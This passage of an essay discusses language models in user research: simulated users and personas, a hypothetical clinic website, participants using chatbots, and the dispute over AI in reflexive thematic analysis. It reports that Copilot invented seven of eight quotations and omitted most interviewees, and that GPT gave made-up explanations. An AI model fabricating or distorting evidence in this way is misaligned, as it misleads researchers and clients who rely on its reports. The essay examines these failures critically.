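The follow-up answers were no better. On multiple-choice and rating questions, GPT's most common answer matched people's most common answer only half the time. When asked for explanations, people mentioned their own experience or said they knew where to look because of an earlier task, while GPT's explanations included made-up complaints about small print. Richer personas, more randomness and the newer GPT-5.2 made the answers more believable but not usefully more accurate, which could mislead a client reading the report.

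All three authors work for UXtweak, which sells a user research platform and whose customers supplied the studies, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also attribute the failures to the nature of language models in general, which is a lot to conclude from two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 was the latest one when they ran the test, and later models may do better.

But their explanation fits an earlier finding they cite. Sanders and colleagues found that models reproduced survey answers well when past surveys had asked about similar issues, but failed on a new issue, support for the war in Ukraine. A designer with a new product is usually also dealing with something past surveys haven't covered.

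Even people who build simulations are cautious. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) presents a tool that forecasts how demanding people will find a task, as measured by a standard NASA questionnaire. Its makers want designers to use it to improve early versions, and accept that simulated people can't yet fully replace real ones. They also want HCI researchers to build a benchmark from classic user studies and set standards for which kinds of research can safely be automated. That seems a better way to settle the panel's question than choosing to embrace or resist AI, because the answer could differ between kinds of study.

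### Personas without people behind them

A persona describes an imaginary target user's personality, goals and frustrations to remind designers whom they are designing for. Rogers and colleagues call AI-generated personas convincing and useful, but also report the objections that nobody can tell how the model produced the personas or how well they represent the real users. The personas may be biased, and the design team may leave people out without noticing. These objections come from a 2025 paper in which Amin and colleagues list twenty challenges and ask in the title whether such personas are harmful.

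Rogers and colleagues add that these concerns "are not an issue when humans have generated them". I disagree, because a persona that a designer makes up, such as "Margaret, 74, hates computers", has no more evidence behind it than one generated by a model. The important difference is whether the persona is based on research. If Margaret summarises nine interviews, a colleague can ask to see them and may find that four of the nine people like computers.

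By the same reasoning, a team could have a model draft the personas from the team's own interviews. The team could then check each detail against the transcripts, which would answer most of the objection about origin. The objection about representation would remain, because the model can't make up for people the team never interviewed.

Schmidt and colleagues see generated users as a way to include groups that researchers struggle to reach, but teams also have the least real data on these groups to check the model against. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate simulated users in conversation, cites a 2025 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. They warn that language models used in place of participants can misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them. A model's portrayal of a deaf patient, for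 example, may therefore most mislead a team that has never met one.

### A clinic designed with synthetic patients

Suppose a clinic wants to move its bookings from the telephone to a website. The design team is short of time, so it tests the site only on 200 patients simulated by a language model.

The team might learn from the model that the site has no way to cancel an appointment, or that one page says "clinician" and the next says "doctor". Kuric and colleagues mention an earlier tool that used a language model to test apps and found more bugs than the methods it was compared with. They also describe a tool that lets researchers rehearse a study before inviting participants. In a rehearsal, the team could discover that one of its questions makes no sense before taking up a real patient's time.

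Next, the team asks the 200 synthetic patients where they would click to cancel an appointment. 188 choose "My appointments", and the team moves on. Suppose that out of 100 real patients, 60 would have clicked there, 25 would have clicked "Contact us" and 15 would have tried the banner with the clinic's name. The model predicted the most common choice correctly, but not that two in five patients would start in the wrong place. If patients cancel 150 appointments a week, that is 60 false starts. Some of those patients will ring the clinic, which the website was meant to prevent, and others will give up and miss their appointments without cancelling.

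The team could also miss people it never thought to simulate, such as a man whose daughter books everything for him and needs her own login, or a woman who shares a phone with her husband and doesn't want a text message that names the clinic. The model could simulate either of them on request, but the team would have to know about them first. The team might learn about both by spending a morning in the waiting room.

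A conversation with the receptionist, whom the team left out because she isn't a patient, might also help. She knows who rings at eight o'clock every Monday and which symptoms are too urgent for an online form. The designers of the Cape Town bus display similarly overlooked the conductors until they tried the display in a real station.

Consulting patients also gives them some influence over a service they depend on, which no simulation can do, however accurate it becomes. The team could still save time by using the model to remove obvious faults in the first week, then watching ten patients and the receptionist use the corrected version.

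### When real participants use AI

If the team recruits its patients online, it may get a chatbot's answers anyway. Rogers and colleagues report that "significant numbers" of participants on the recruitment websites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk use generative AI to help them answer. Their evidence is *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, which Veselovsky and colleagues published in Communications of the ACM in 2025. Rogers and colleagues give no percentage in the panel text, and they ask what a researcher should do about a practice that puts the findings in doubt.

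The damage depends on how the AI's answers differ from people's own. Suppose 200 people rate the booking site from 1 to 7. 160 answer for themselves, half giving it a 2 and half a 6. The other 40 paste the question into a chatbot, which gives a 6 every time. The measured share of unhappy users falls from 50% to 40%. Recruiting 2,000 people wouldn't correct this if one in five still used a chatbot.

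A patient who writes poor English might describe her own bad experience at a clinic and have a chatbot correct the grammar. Her answer is still evidence about the clinic, and a researcher who discarded it would lose the sort of person online studies tend to miss. It would not be evidence if she had asked the chatbot what to complain about.

The practice also makes synthetic users harder to test. If some of the "real" answers in a comparison came from a chatbot, the simulation will look more lifelike than it is. Clicks on a picture are probably less likely than written answers to come from a chatbot, because using one to produce them takes more effort.

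Researchers can avoid much of this by meeting participants. Reicherts and colleagues had their investors join by video call, where pasting in answers would be awkward. In a study in the wild, researchers can see what people do as well as what they write. Both methods cost more than an online survey, which is partly why companies can sell artificial participants.

### Who interprets the interviews

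Suppose the team does the research properly and interviews 30 patients at the clinic. It now has several hundred pages of transcripts, and somebody suggests giving them to a language model.

Many HCI researchers would use reflexive thematic analysis here, a method developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. The researcher reads the interviews closely, labels passages with codes and builds themes from them, treating her own perspective as a resource rather than a bias to remove. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, relays their distinction between a topic and a theme. "Good experiences in healthcare" is a topic, which anyone could name before reading the data, while "Validation of my personhood" is a theme because it interprets what different experiences have in common. At the clinic, "problems with booking" would be a topic, and "having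 to prove I'm ill enough" might be a theme.

In October 2025 Braun and Clarke joined Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine in an open letter rejecting generative AI for this kind of research, and 419 researchers signed it. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises the letter's three reasons: AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research is for humans to do, and AI harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. Susanne Friese, who develops ways of analysing interviews with AI, replied in a blog post and then, with three colleagues, in a journal article.

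Friese accepts that the researcher has to make sense of the data, but says the letter wrongly assumes that anyone wants AI to take over that role. Rogers and colleagues quote her as saying that rejecting AI for this reason is like rejecting highlighters because they can't interpret a text.

The highlighter comparison makes AI look better than it is, because a reader chooses what to highlight, whereas a model asked for themes chooses them itself. Causal Map's *GenAI is distracted by shiny things* (2025), a post that is otherwise favourable to Friese's work, raises a similar problem with her claim that categories built up over weeks of coding reappear within minutes when researchers use AI. The post suggests that she is making a mistake Braun and Clarke criticise, that of claiming themes "emerged from the text". The highlighter comparison works better for a narrow job such as finding a half-remembered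 remark, which Glessmer can imagine using AI to do, although she distrusts AI summaries.

The letter calls AI inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including the first coding. Friese thinks researchers should use it to augment their work. In a paper with Nguyen-Trung, which Glessmer summarises, she assigns the "what", such as summaries and contrasting quotations, to AI and leaves the "how", "why" and "so what" to the researcher. She and Nguyen-Trung point out that researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues.

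Scaife and Rogers would recognise that argument, but someone who draws a diagram while thinking makes her own choices about what to include, whereas an AI summary has left things out before she reads it. Nguyen-Trung and Friese also see coding as a way round the limits of human memory, which a model doesn't share, so they would replace coding with a conversation with the model about the data. Yet by Glessmer's account they warn that researchers who skip coding by hand may not know their data well enough to judge a conclusion. An experiment could test whether talking to a model teaches a researcher as much as coding does, perhaps by questioning researchers who had used each method about the interviews a month later.

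**Harm.** In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) call for "ethical responsibility", which acknowledges the problem but doesn't establish how much harm a faster analysis would justify. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the environmental concern raised in the letter but thinks it calls for better governance and that a complete ban goes too far. The objection applies equally to using AI for emails or computer code, so it gives researchers a reason to use less AI everywhere, and better models wouldn't remove it. Rogers and colleagues omit it from their summary of the letter, and Rogers's definition of human-centred AI similarly overlooks the hidden workers who concern Guest.

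### What the tests can settle

Jowsey also led a practical test in which her team gave Microsoft's Copilot five sets of interviews and asked for a full thematic analysis. The results differed depending on who ran the test. For one set, about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, Copilot produced eight quotations, inventing seven and altering one. It also left out the practitioners, who made up 21 of the 33 people interviewed.

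De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames the set-up, because the team had supplied all the interviews at once and asked for every step in a single prompt. He reran that set in smaller pieces, one step at a time. He then checked 21 of the resulting quotations and traced all of them to the interviews, although the model had shortened four.

That is a big improvement, but finding no fabrications in a sample of 21 is still compatible with up to about 13% of the rest being invented. The model also garbled one quotation when shortening it. A practitioner had complained that there was never any childcare "or school holidays or whatever", and added that this was a basic thing "we need to be able to provide". The model cut the middle and joined the ends to produce "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". De Paoli considers the quotation still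 relevant, and it is, but it is not what the practitioner said.

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) are also critical in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*. De Paoli quotes their objection that researchers can't see how the model works, and replies that people fly in aeroplanes they don't understand. But airlines have safety records and inspectors, while a researcher using a chatbot has to inspect it herself.

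Supporters of AI also cite how often it agrees with experts. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of 371 classroom transcripts in which AI matched human analysts 96% of the time. Goh runs a company that sells AI for this kind of analysis. Agreement is a sensible measure for spotting when a pupil gives a reason, but a poor one for reflexive analysis, where two good researchers may read the same interview differently. Nguyen-Trung and Friese themselves object to using it there.

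Goh's better evidence comes from a case where the AI counted a pupil's personal story as evidence for an argument after the analysts had dismissed it. The disagreement made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning, and the AI didn't need to understand the story to prompt this. He also notes that analysing the transcripts by hand would have taken two assistants most of an academic year, so without AI a poorer team might not have analysed them at all.

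None of this would persuade someone who thinks the researcher's own reading is the purpose of the method. A ghostwriter can write an accurate and moving diary, but the person named on it still hasn't kept a diary. De Paoli calls such objections metaphysical and wants to judge the results. That is fair when a clinic only needs to know why people miss appointments, but less fair to a researcher who never claimed that her results could be separated from her own reading.

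Greenhalgh's distinction between analysis led by AI and practice led by humans is more useful to the clinic's team than a ban or unrestricted use. Two team members could read all 30 interviews and write down their themes before asking a chatbot for passages that contradict those themes. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, which argues against excluding such tools, points out that many models are open and can run locally, so the team could keep the patients' words on the clinic's own computers. If the model finds a patient who liked waiting in the telephone queue because somebody always answered in the end, the team can return to her interview and work out how it affects the theme it contradicts.
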